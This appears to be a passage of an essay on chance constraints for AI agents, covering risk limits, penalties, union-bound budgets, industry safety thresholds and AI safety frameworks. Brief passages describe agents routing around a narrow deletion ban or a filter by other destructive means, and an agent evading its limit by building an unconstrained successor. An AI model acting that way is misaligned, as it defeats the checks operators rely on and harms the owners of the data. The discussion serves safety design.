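# Designing AI agents to keep the probability of catastrophic actions below a set limit

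## What it means to limit the probability of an unacceptable outcome

A chance constraint requires the probability of a specified event to stay at or below a set limit. Planners use one when ruling out the event entirely is impossible or wildly impractical. *Chance-constraint method* (Li, 2015) lists reservoir management, power supply, investment and the routing of unmanned vehicles among its uses. Researchers now apply chance constraints to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by choosing one action after another. An agent built on a language model takes a request in plain words, calls a tool such as a file system or a payment service, reads the result and chooses its next action. Some calls cannot be undone, such as those that delete a database or wire a payment. Baheri and Wei (2026) give these examples in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents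 via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* and argue for bounding the probability that the agent ever makes such a call before its task ends.

To state that as a problem one needs a few terms. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks its next action from what it has seen. The horizon is the number of steps, or the period, over which the probability counts. The forbidden event is the outcome to limit, and the risk level ε is the highest probability of it that the operator will permit. Reward is a number that measures how well the task went. The problem is then:

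maximize expected reward, subject to P(forbidden event within the horizon) ≤ ε.

The probability covers everything random in a run: the starting situation, the way the environment responds and any random choices in the policy itself. Reward only ranks the policies that meet the limit, so no amount of reward makes up for exceeding it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing the safety requirement. All seven have the same reward objective and differ only in the constraint.

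The mathematics of limiting the probability of an unacceptable outcome is much older than AI agents. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced it in 1959, in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty. They sought sequential decision rules, which are close to an agent's policy, rather than a single fixed plan. Charnes and Cooper (1963) wrote in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* that the method "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits".

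### Constraint or penalty

Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up a shared file store. Plan A deletes files aggressively. It saves the staff 100 hours but has a 2% chance of permanently destroying a protected record. Plan B does more checks before deleting files. It saves 80 hours and has a 0.05% chance of the same loss. The company sets the limit, ε, at 0.1%, so the agent chooses plan B because only that plan is within the limit.

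The company could instead have set a penalty, in hours, for losing a record and had the agent maximize the hours saved minus the expected penalty. With a penalty of 500 hours, plan A scores 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 90 and plan B scores 80 − 0.0005 × 500 = 79.75, so the agent chooses A. It would choose B only if the penalty exceeded about 1,026 hours, the value of c at which 100 − 0.02c = 80 − 0.0005c.

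| | Hours saved | Chance of loss | Score, penalty 500 | Score, penalty 1,100 | Within ε = 0.1%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 100 | 2% | 90 | 78 | no |
| Plan B | 80 | 0.05% | 79.75 | 79.45 | yes |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | yes |

Any penalty between 1,026 and 160,000 hours leads the agent to choose B; above that, the agent does nothing. The range is wide, but nobody could locate its lower end without already knowing the hours and risks of both plans. It also changes with the task. If plan A saved 200 hours, a penalty of 2,000 hours would no longer rule it out. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this their main practical objection. A penalty coefficient sets a trade-off and determines the resulting level of harm only indirectly. In one of their examples, which concerns a neural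 network's size rather than its safety, a search for the right coefficient took seven full training runs. They also argue that constraints help accountability, because raising ε visibly changes a requirement, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning.

Sometimes no penalty selects the best plan within the limit. Suppose a third plan, C, saves 80.2 hours at a risk of 0.09%, which makes it the best of the three within the limit. C outscores B only if the penalty is below 500 hours and outscores A only if the penalty is above about 1,037 hours, so no single penalty selects C. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same thing for a smooth problem in which every fixed penalty puts the answer at one end of an interval, while the constrained solution lies inside it.

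If the agent may randomize, it could run plan A with probability 2.56% and plan B otherwise. This brings the total risk to exactly 0.1% and the expected saving to 80.5 hours, which is better than B or C. The agent meets the limit if the risk is calculated before the draw, but if the draw selects A, the company's records face a 2% risk. An operator who finds that unacceptable has to require that every plan the agent might execute meet the limit by itself.

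Penalties can still be appropriate. If the company would trade a lost record for 500 hours of work, plan A is the better choice, and the constraint makes the company lose about ten hours a run. Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements and leave soft preferences to penalties.

### Objections to a fixed limit

The opposite complaint is that a constant ε is too rigid. *Vulcan* (2018) presents a planning algorithm based on the observation that mission designers accept a greater chance of failure when the riskier mission would yield much more. With ε at 0.1%, the file-cleaning agent would reject a plan that saved 10,000 hours at a risk of 0.11% and choose a permitted plan that saved 80 hours. *Vulcan* instead lets the permitted probability depend on the expected reward. That seems reasonable when the same party would receive the gain and bear the loss, but it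 is harder to defend when the records at risk belong to somebody else.

In the 1970s, decision theorists raised a deeper problem, which is that information can have negative value under a chance constraint, so that a planner would do better not to learn it. Blau gave an example in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974). To see how this can happen with the file store, suppose that one store in a hundred has a faulty index, and that plan B loses a record in 5% of runs on those stores but is harmless on the others. The overall risk is 0.05%, so plan B is allowed on every store. Now suppose the agent has a scan that takes no time and detects the faulty index. If the limit applies afresh after the scan, the agent must stop on the faulty stores, and the expected saving drops from 80 hours to 79.2.

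In exchange for the missing 0.8 hours, the agent removed all the risk, which the objective doesn't reward. If the limit applies once, to the whole policy, the paradox goes away, since a policy can always ignore a scan. But then the agent may knowingly run a plan with a 5% chance of disaster on a store it has just found to be faulty. Because agents learn as they go, whoever sets the limit has to decide which of the two readings they mean.

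Hogan, Morris and Thompson went further in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), calling the approach "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They preferred models with recourse, in which a planner can take corrective action, at a penalty, after things go wrong. Charnes and Cooper replied in 1983, in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”*, that the critics had analyzed their own example incorrectly. The dispute did not settle the question about information, which *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* took up again in 1987. The argument for recourse is weaker when harm is irreversible, because no corrective action exists. One can still assign a penalty to the loss, but this is the penalty approach again, and the size of the penalty is still difficult to determine.

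### Limits on average harm

Most safety training for learning agents limits the average harm. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual constrained method for language models, Safe RLHF. It trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the expected harm score under a threshold. Chittepu and colleagues object that this gives no guarantee about rare, severe harms.

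A limit of 1 on average damage allows a policy that does damage of 10 in 9% of runs and none in the rest, because its average is 0.9. Yet this policy does severe damage ninety times as often as a probability limit ε of 0.1% would allow. The limit on average damage also allows a policy that does damage of 0.9 in every run. As Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) remark in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, violations in every run are acceptable under an average limit as long as their amount stays below the threshold.

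*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy experiment in which an agent can, at each step, go left for one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If average damage is capped at 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. If damage is capped at 5 in every run, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times. Both policies earn an average reward of 5. The second always does 5 units of damage, while the first does more than 10 in about 13% of runs. The average limit gives the agent no reason to prefer the steadier policy.

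One can force an average limit to do the work of a probability limit by making it tight enough. If damage is never negative, the share of runs with damage of 10 or more cannot exceed the average divided by 10, so an average limit of 0.01 guarantees 0.1%. It also throws out a policy that does a trivial 0.5 of damage in each run and never anything worse. (Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst ε share of cases, is a different way to make an average respond to the tail.)

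For a yes-or-no event in a single decision, the two kinds of limit are the same. If a lost record counts as 1 and no loss as 0, plan A's average damage is 0.02, which is its probability of a loss. The same holds over many steps if the event can happen at most once. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022) uses this to plan for a drone that has to meet a ground vehicle. Its planner assigns a score of 1 to the step that enters the failure state and 0 to every other step, so the expected total score equals the probability of failure.

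When violations can repeat, the expected number of violations is an upper bound on the probability of at least one, and it can be much higher than that probability. Wachi and colleagues derive the bound from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose a wrong path setting, present in 0.1% of runs, makes the agent destroy fifty protected records, and nothing else goes wrong. The probability of at least one loss is 0.1%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. But the expected number of losses is 0.05 per run, fifty times a limit of 0.001 on the expected number.

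So a limit on the count is safe but can rule out good policies. Chen and colleagues show that, over steps 0 to T, an agent that uses the tightened average limit gives up at most λεT/(T+1) in reward, where λ measures how fast the best achievable reward rises as that limit loosens. The result assumes a policy class rich enough to represent any policy. A small ε suggests a small loss, but λ depends on ε and is large for tasks where safety is hard to achieve.

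The same distinction matters in robotics. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends a training method from limits on expected cost to limits on the probability of a collision during an episode, because the two are not equivalent and robot operators often want the second.

### Bans

Setting ε to zero turns the constraint into a ban on the outcome. In the file store, neither plan meets this limit, so the agent can only do nothing. Baheri and Wei note that a filter that allows an agent only to halt meets every limit, including zero, and call it "safe and useless". Wachi and colleagues describe a milder general pattern in which requirements that must hold with probability one usually increase safety and reduce reward.

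Instead of limiting the probability of a loss, the company could ban deletion by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete. A ban is easy to enforce because it requires no estimate of risk, but whether it is wise depends on the alternatives. If the agent could save 70 hours by moving old files to an archive, with no chance of a loss, plan B would save only ten more hours at a 0.05% risk, and many companies would prefer the ban.

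### The risk level and the confidence parameter

The plans' risks have so far been taken as given, but in practice they are estimated from data, and the estimate may be wrong. Baheri and Wei compute a bound from logs of past runs. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, any controller behind their filter reaches an unsafe state within the horizon with probability at most ε. The confidence parameter δ is an upper limit on the probability that the logs were unrepresentative and the certified bound is false.

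Suppose ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%. At the limit set by ε, about 100 of the agent's runs in 100,000 end in a loss. The limit δ applies to the evidence: if many companies each collected their own logs and computed a certificate in the same way, up to one in twenty could get a false one. A company with a false certificate has it in every run, so its loss rate may be far above 0.1%, and running the agent more often won't correct the error.

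Before anyone collects the logs, we can conclude only that a future run's probability of a loss is at most ε + δ, here 5.1%. A small ε therefore gives a weaker guarantee than it appears to when δ is large. Reducing δ takes relatively little extra data, because δ enters Baheri and Wei's formula through a logarithm. With 100 combinations of situation and action and two possible results for each, reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% takes about 47% more data for the same precision.

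The two numbers are easy to confuse, partly because notation varies between papers. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses δ for the permitted probability of a violation and ζ for the confidence parameter. A guarantee can also have a confidence parameter δ but no limit ε on the probability of a violation. Chittepu and colleagues mention high-confidence versions of Safe RLHF, which certify that the average harm score is probably below its threshold. The policy that does severe damage in 9% of runs can still pass that test, however small δ is.

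### Individual and joint constraints

The meaning of a 0.1% limit also depends on what it covers. An individual chance constraint applies to one requirement or one step, while a joint chance constraint puts a single limit on the probability that anything forbidden happens at any step within the horizon. Miller and Wagner studied the joint form in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965).

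Li gives the example of a pension fund that must meet payments for 15 years. Individual constraints limit the chance of insolvency in each year separately, so the chance of at least one bad year can be much higher. If the chance is 1% each year, the chance over 15 years is 14% if the years are independent, and can be as high as 15% if they are not. A joint constraint limits the chance of insolvency over the whole period. It shifts the fund further toward short-term bonds and leaves it with less cash at the end. It is also much harder to compute. With normally distributed payments, each individual constraint reduces to a linear inequality, while the joint constraint requires calculating the probability of a 15-dimensional event.

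The difference is just as large for AI systems. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as meeting each constraint a user sets with a probability the user sets. Its example is a language model that produces harmful outputs in under 1% of cases. If the rate is 1% and outputs are independent, someone who reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful output. Lu and Yi's constraints are joint over time, because each covers the total cost of a whole run, but each type of cost has its own limit. An agent limited to a 0.1% chance of losing records and a 0.1% chance of leaking them may therefore do one or the other in up to 0.2% of runs.

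The company cares whether the record still exists at the end of the run, regardless of which command destroyed it, so only the joint reading fits the file-cleaning agent. If the 0.1% limit applied to each deletion separately, an agent could make 200 deletions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of destroying a record, and would lose at least one record in 18% of its runs.

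## Defining the forbidden event and choosing the permitted probability

Nobody can check a 0.1% limit on "losing a protected record" until the company has decided what a loss is. A deleted file may sit in a recycle folder for a month. A backup may hold last year's version, or a version that takes three weeks to retrieve. For the file-cleaning agent, a usable definition of the forbidden event could be:

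> Sixty days after the run, the company cannot restore within 24 hours the latest version of at least one record that was on the protected list when the run began, and it could have done so without the run.

A script can test nearly all of this by trying to restore every record on the list. The list dates from the start of the run because an agent could otherwise meet the limit by removing records from it. The sixty-day wait is longer than the recycle folder keeps deleted files, so losses that become permanent only when the folder empties still count. The final clause is harder to test because the company can't observe what would have happened without the run, but logs of which process last touched the record are usually enough to decide.

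Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries and listed the choices involved in setting one for the most capable AI models: which harms count, over what period, in which places and through what kind of causal link. They suggest that a 12-month period would suit the business cycle, but it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The limit may have to cover the whole world because AI companies sell everywhere. They offer a causal rule that counts harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers whom AI displaces.

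### Events that are too narrow or too broad

Suppose the company instead forbids the agent to run the delete command on a protected record. The company can detect that event immediately from its logs, but the rule doesn't cover overwriting the record, moving it to a temporary folder that empties overnight, or destroying the key that decrypts it. An agent rewarded for freeing disk space has an incentive to find these alternatives. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with agents that carry out transactions for customers. A filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. So far, only this study has reported that result.

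A definition that is too broad can make the limit either unworkable or too loose to prevent serious harm. If the event is "any damage to company data", losing a temporary file counts, and perhaps 3% of runs lose one. The company must then either accept an agent that does nothing or raise ε to, say, 4%. At 4%, permanent losses of protected records could rise twentyfold, from 0.05% of runs to 1%, without exceeding the limit. If both kinds of damage matter, each needs its own event definition and ε.

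Even a well-chosen event can be mistranslated when someone writes it in a form that software can check, and a proof that the agent follows the mistranslated rule then covers a different event. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, language models correctly translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases.

When the harm is rare or slow to appear, the limit can apply to an earlier event that may lead to it. For example, the company could limit deletions made without a verified backup. If one in 50 of these deletions causes a permanent loss, and each run has at most one, then a 0.1% limit on runs with a loss corresponds to a 5% limit on runs with such a deletion. Koessler and colleagues note that the probability of the earlier event is usually easier to estimate, but that it is harder to decide what probability is acceptable.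 The one-in-50 rate comes from past behavior and may change if the agent deletes different files.

### Whose actions count

The definition above refers to the run, so it also covers any subagent the agent asks for help. A limit on only the agent's own commands would miss deletions made by a subagent. If the agent handed over all deletions, its own measured risk would fall to zero, but the records would be in as much danger as before.

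For systems with several parts, *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers first argue that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then look for ways the parts could cause one together. In the file store, one agent might mark old records as duplicates and another might delete anything marked as a duplicate, so the records would be lost even though each agent did only what its instructions permit.

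An agent that trains models or edits other agents' instructions can also do harm through a system that keeps running after the agent itself has stopped. In the worst case, it meets its own limit by building a successor that has none. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes this route in its sabotage threshold, which covers AI systems that could plausibly cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". In the near term, Anthropic is mostly concerned about systems used inside AI companies, which could manipulate how their successors are trained.

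A rise in the odds of a later catastrophe is the right concern, but nobody can observe it when it happens. An operator who needs a limit for daily use could add a second forbidden event that appears in logs, such as creating or modifying another agent without a person's approval.

Legal responsibility can be as hard to trace as technical causation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that one firm may build a model, a second may adapt it and a third may run it, and that there is no standard method for listing who depends on whom. If each firm defines the event to cover only its own component, a loss caused by the interaction of two components may not count toward any firm's limit.

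### Harm that would have happened anyway

If employees cleaning records manually destroy a protected one 0.2% of the time, an agent that does so 0.1% of the time is an improvement. A company might therefore prefer to limit how much the agent increases risk compared with not using it. Koessler and colleagues favor this "marginal" limit where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

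The difficulty is choosing the baseline. A developer might compare its new model with a world without AI, with its own previous model or with its competitors' models. Suppose each new model may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of some disaster, measured from the model before it. After twenty releases, the yearly risk could be two percentage points higher, even though every release met the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this slow accumulation, which a developer can prevent by measuring every release against the same baseline, fixed at a stated date.

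### From a yearly limit to a limit per action

A regulator or an insurer will probably think in years, while software that checks an agent has to decide about one action at a time. Let p be the probability that a single action causes the forbidden event, and N the number of actions in the year. If the actions are independent,

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63% over a million actions and above 99% over five million. A widely used agent may take that many actions, so a risk that sounds negligible for one action can become close to a certainty.

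Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, can convert a yearly limit ε into a limit for each action. If an agent takes N actions a year and each has probability p of causing the event, then P(at least one event) ≤ Np. Setting p = ε/N keeps the yearly probability at or below ε. For a yearly limit of 1% and a billion actions, p may be at most 0.01/1,000,000,000, or one in 100 billion.

The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the largest permissible p is only about 0.5% higher than the bound allows. If they cluster, the bound can be much stricter than necessary. For example, if all billion actions rely on the same piece of code, so that either all of them fail or none does, the yearly probability equals p, and p could be as high as 1% without breaking the limit. But an operator may use that larger value only after establishing that the failures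 occur together, and few operators know this about their agents.

The arithmetic is also valid only if N is a cap. If customers use the agent ten times as much as planned, the guarantee weakens from 1% to 10% a year, even though no single action has become more dangerous.

Most actions can't do irreversible harm, which helps. The union bound only requires the separate probabilities to sum to at most ε, so harmless actions take nothing from the total. If only one action in 10,000 could cause the event, those 100,000 dangerous actions may each carry a risk of one in ten million. (How to divide a budget among the steps of one plan is a separate problem.)

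### Limits in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on risks that people already run. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Those other accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal comes to about 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulator also compared nuclear power with coal, the competing source of electricity.

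Deaths at such rates are too rare to measure, so the regulator's staff work with limits on reactor accidents instead: damage to the reactor core at most once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactivity at most once in 100,000. These limits apply to each reactor, so if a country had 100 reactors, all exactly at the core-damage limit, the chance of core damage in at least one of them could be as high as 1% a year.

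In civil aviation, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulators' guidance explains how they calculated this limit. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. New aircraft were expected to do no worse, so the regulators limited the combined probability of all such system failures to one in ten million per flight-hour. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity, and allowed each an equal share of one in a billion. This calculation also uses the union bound, applied to types of failure instead of actions.

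IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
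| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The required level depends on how much risk the system has to remove. If the chemical reactor overheats once in ten years and the owners will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years, the shutdown may fail on at most 1 in 2,000 demands, which requires level 3. A shield, a component that blocks an agent's dangerous calls, does a similar job. A busy agent would send it demands many times a day, so the hourly column would apply. In that column, level 4 allows a dangerous failure about once in 10,000 to 100,000 years of continuous operation.

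Units matter when borrowing such numbers. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour, one in a billion per hour means one in a trillion per action. The precedents are also weaker than they appear, because the figures in aviation and in IEC 61508 describe random hardware failures. For software mistakes, both systems require stricter development methods as the danger rises, but neither requires an estimate of how probable a mistake is. A language model is software, so its errors are of a kind for which these industries never set a number.

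The industries don't agree either. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, apparently because they copied one another. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Part of the difference comes from how many hazards each limit covers. US launch regulators once allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three, close to the earlier total of 90.

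Regulators could also derive a limit from costs and benefits, but few have done so systematically. Koessler and colleagues name shipping regulators as an exception. These regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, measured by airline revenue, and applied the ratio to ships. For AI this method would leave out a great deal, because revenue doesn't capture benefits such as scientific discoveries.

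### What AI rules and company frameworks specify

Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit for AI of this form: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points. They do not give values for X or Y. They call this a risk threshold and contrast it with a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Risk thresholds concern the harm itself, but estimates of the risk are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues advise using risk thresholds when deciding where to set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds.

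The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) follows a similar pattern. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimates can be in words such as "unlikely" and "high". They then define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, allow a safety margin and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. The code sets no probability limit, and each company writes its own criteria. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2, 2026.

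US state laws define the harm more precisely. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The wording on probability is vague. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", and Anthropic (2026) recommends the same standard in its proposal for legislation on advanced AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds that California penalizes developers only for breaking their own frameworks and sets no minimum that every developer must meet.

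The frameworks set no permitted probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed those of twelve developers and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept in terms of both severity and probability. The entries below for OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind refer to the 2025 versions.

| Rule or framework | Harm it describes | Permitted probability of that harm |
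| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Each company defines its own tiers | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None |
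| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | None |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Existential threats or the destabilization of global systems | None; it calls for a "strong argument" |

xAI does have numerical limits, but they apply to test scores. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI's model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK. To turn the first number into a probability of harm, one would need to know how many people ask such questions with bad intentions, how many times they try and how much the answers help them. For a determined person who can ask a hundred times, 1 in 20 may be no obstacle at all.

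Other thresholds depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", a significant increase in someone's ability to do harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that nobody can enforce such a phrase consistently until it is given a number.

Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They compare the result with SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but acknowledge that the law counts damage from a single incident whereas their total covers a year. This is a large mismatch, because an expected $1 billion a year could come from a million thefts of $1,000 or from a 1% chance of one attack that costs $100 billion. A limit on expected harm treats these cases alike, but SB 53 would not count any of the thefts as catastrophic, even if one model carried out all of them.

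Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards doesn't depend on that estimate. It applies when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. To avoid reacting to a single lucky run, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end of that interval above zero, so a single lucky run does set off the trigger. Requiring the lower end to be above, say, 5% would do what they intend.

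### Does anything change at ε?

A risk of 0.101% is barely worse than one of 0.099%, so someone who judges plans by expected value will find a fixed limit of 0.1% arbitrary in two ways. It forbids a plan slightly over the limit no matter how large the gain, and it gives the agent no reason to reduce a risk that is already below the limit. The first objection came up in connection with *Vulcan*. The second is just as serious for an agent that optimizes. Under the 0.1% limit, the file-cleaning agent picks plan C (80.2 hours, 0.09% risk) over plan B (80 hours, 0.05% risk), nearly doubling the risk to gain 12 minutes.

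Many industries use two limits for this. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. If the risk is between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This rule is known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, the upper limit on the risk of death for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and the lower limit is 1 in a million.

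An agent can do something similar by combining a constraint with a penalty. If the penalty for a lost record is 1,000 hours, plan A scores 80, plan B 79.5 and plan C 79.3. An agent using only the penalty would choose A, despite its 2% risk, and one using only the 0.1% limit would choose C. An agent using both chooses B, because the limit rules out A and B scores higher than C. The limit excludes a plan that a badly chosen penalty would have allowed, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer less risk within the limit.

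That answers the complaint about risk below ε but not the complaint about the sharp cutoff at ε. The best defense of the cutoff is that outsiders can check it. To audit an agent that maximizes expected value, they have to examine the penalty assigned to a lost record, the estimate of the benefits and the estimate of the risk, and the company controls all three. With a fixed limit, only the estimate of risk is in dispute. Koessler and colleagues add that a company which sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Ramirez and colleagues argue that outsiders can see when a company raises its limit.

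The drawback of a strict limit is that it gives a company a reason to lower an estimate from 0.11% to 0.09%, because the plan then goes from forbidden to permitted. Under a penalty, the same adjustment would change the score only slightly. Koessler and colleagues regard this incentive as a real objection, and suggest outside assessors and checks by regulators. They also think that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not settle them. The case for a strict limit is therefore strongest for events frequent enough to measure, such as the loss of a record, and much weaker for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, where no practical amount of testing could confirm the estimate.

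### Permitted acts that together exceed the limit

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a different problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop it only by shooting the skier. Suppose morality permits this if the skier means to kill them and absolutely forbids it if the skier is innocent, but you aren't sure which is true. A natural rule is that you may shoot if the probability that the skier is innocent is below some threshold, say 10%.

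Now there are two skiers, two avalanches and two groups of ten, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot on its own but forbids shooting both skiers, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer generalized the difficulty to any theory that gives one kind of reason absolute priority over all others. Such a reason almost never matters if it counts only when it certainly applies, and it forbids nearly everything if it counts at any probability. If it counts only above some threshold probability, two acts can each be permissible even though doing both is not. A chance constraint gives its limit absolute priority over reward.

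For an agent, the paradox arises because risk compounds across runs. Two runs with a 0.08% risk each meet a limit of 0.1%, but together they carry a risk of nearly 0.16%. The usual solution is a joint constraint on all the runs within the horizon, so that whether the agent may start a run depends on what else it has done or will do. This removes the contradiction, but it means that identical runs are treated differently. For example, an agent that has used up its yearly risk allowance by November must refuse a run in December that it would have accepted in March.

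Expected value avoids all this because expected harms add up. A budget based on the union bound avoids it too, since it limits the sum of the separate probabilities. An operator who adopts such a budget has accepted part of the critics' view, that risk within the horizon is a quantity to add up and allocate.

Another reply is that the risks should not be added. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued in a 2008 response to Jackson and Smith that the constraint protects each person separately. Each skier has a claim not to face more than a certain risk of being wrongly shot, and shooting the other skier does not affect that claim. This view is reasonable for a million agent runs that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of losing a different customer's records, because each customer faces only a tiny risk, even though one loss is expected. But it does not help when every run endangers the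 same people, as an action that could start a pandemic would. Each person's risk then grows with every run, so the limit has to cover the total.

### Who bears the risk and who sets the number

In the file store example, the company benefits from the hours saved, but if the records belong to its customers, they bear most of the loss. The company's choice of ε is little evidence of what those customers would accept. The risk can also be fair on average but unfairly distributed, if one group's records are in the store with the faulty index. Many industries therefore set one limit on the risk to any individual and another on accidents that kill many people. Koessler and colleagues also cite US rules for oil and gas facilities, which set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

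For the most capable AI models, developers currently choose the thresholds while the public bears much of the risk. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that documented how it decides what risk to tolerate, and almost none that sought outside advice on it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits. Neither companies nor governments can set them well alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attack and what is vulnerable.

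Competition makes it harder for a company to hold itself to an absolute limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. Anthropic now thinks third parties should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate.

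The union bound supports the view that somebody has to consider the total probability of catastrophe across developers. If ten developers each keep their yearly probability of causing a catastrophe below 1%, the probability that at least one causes it may still be close to 10%. To hold the total to 1%, a regulator would have to limit each developer to about 0.1%, and lower that limit as more developers entered the field.

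## Planning many steps under one limit

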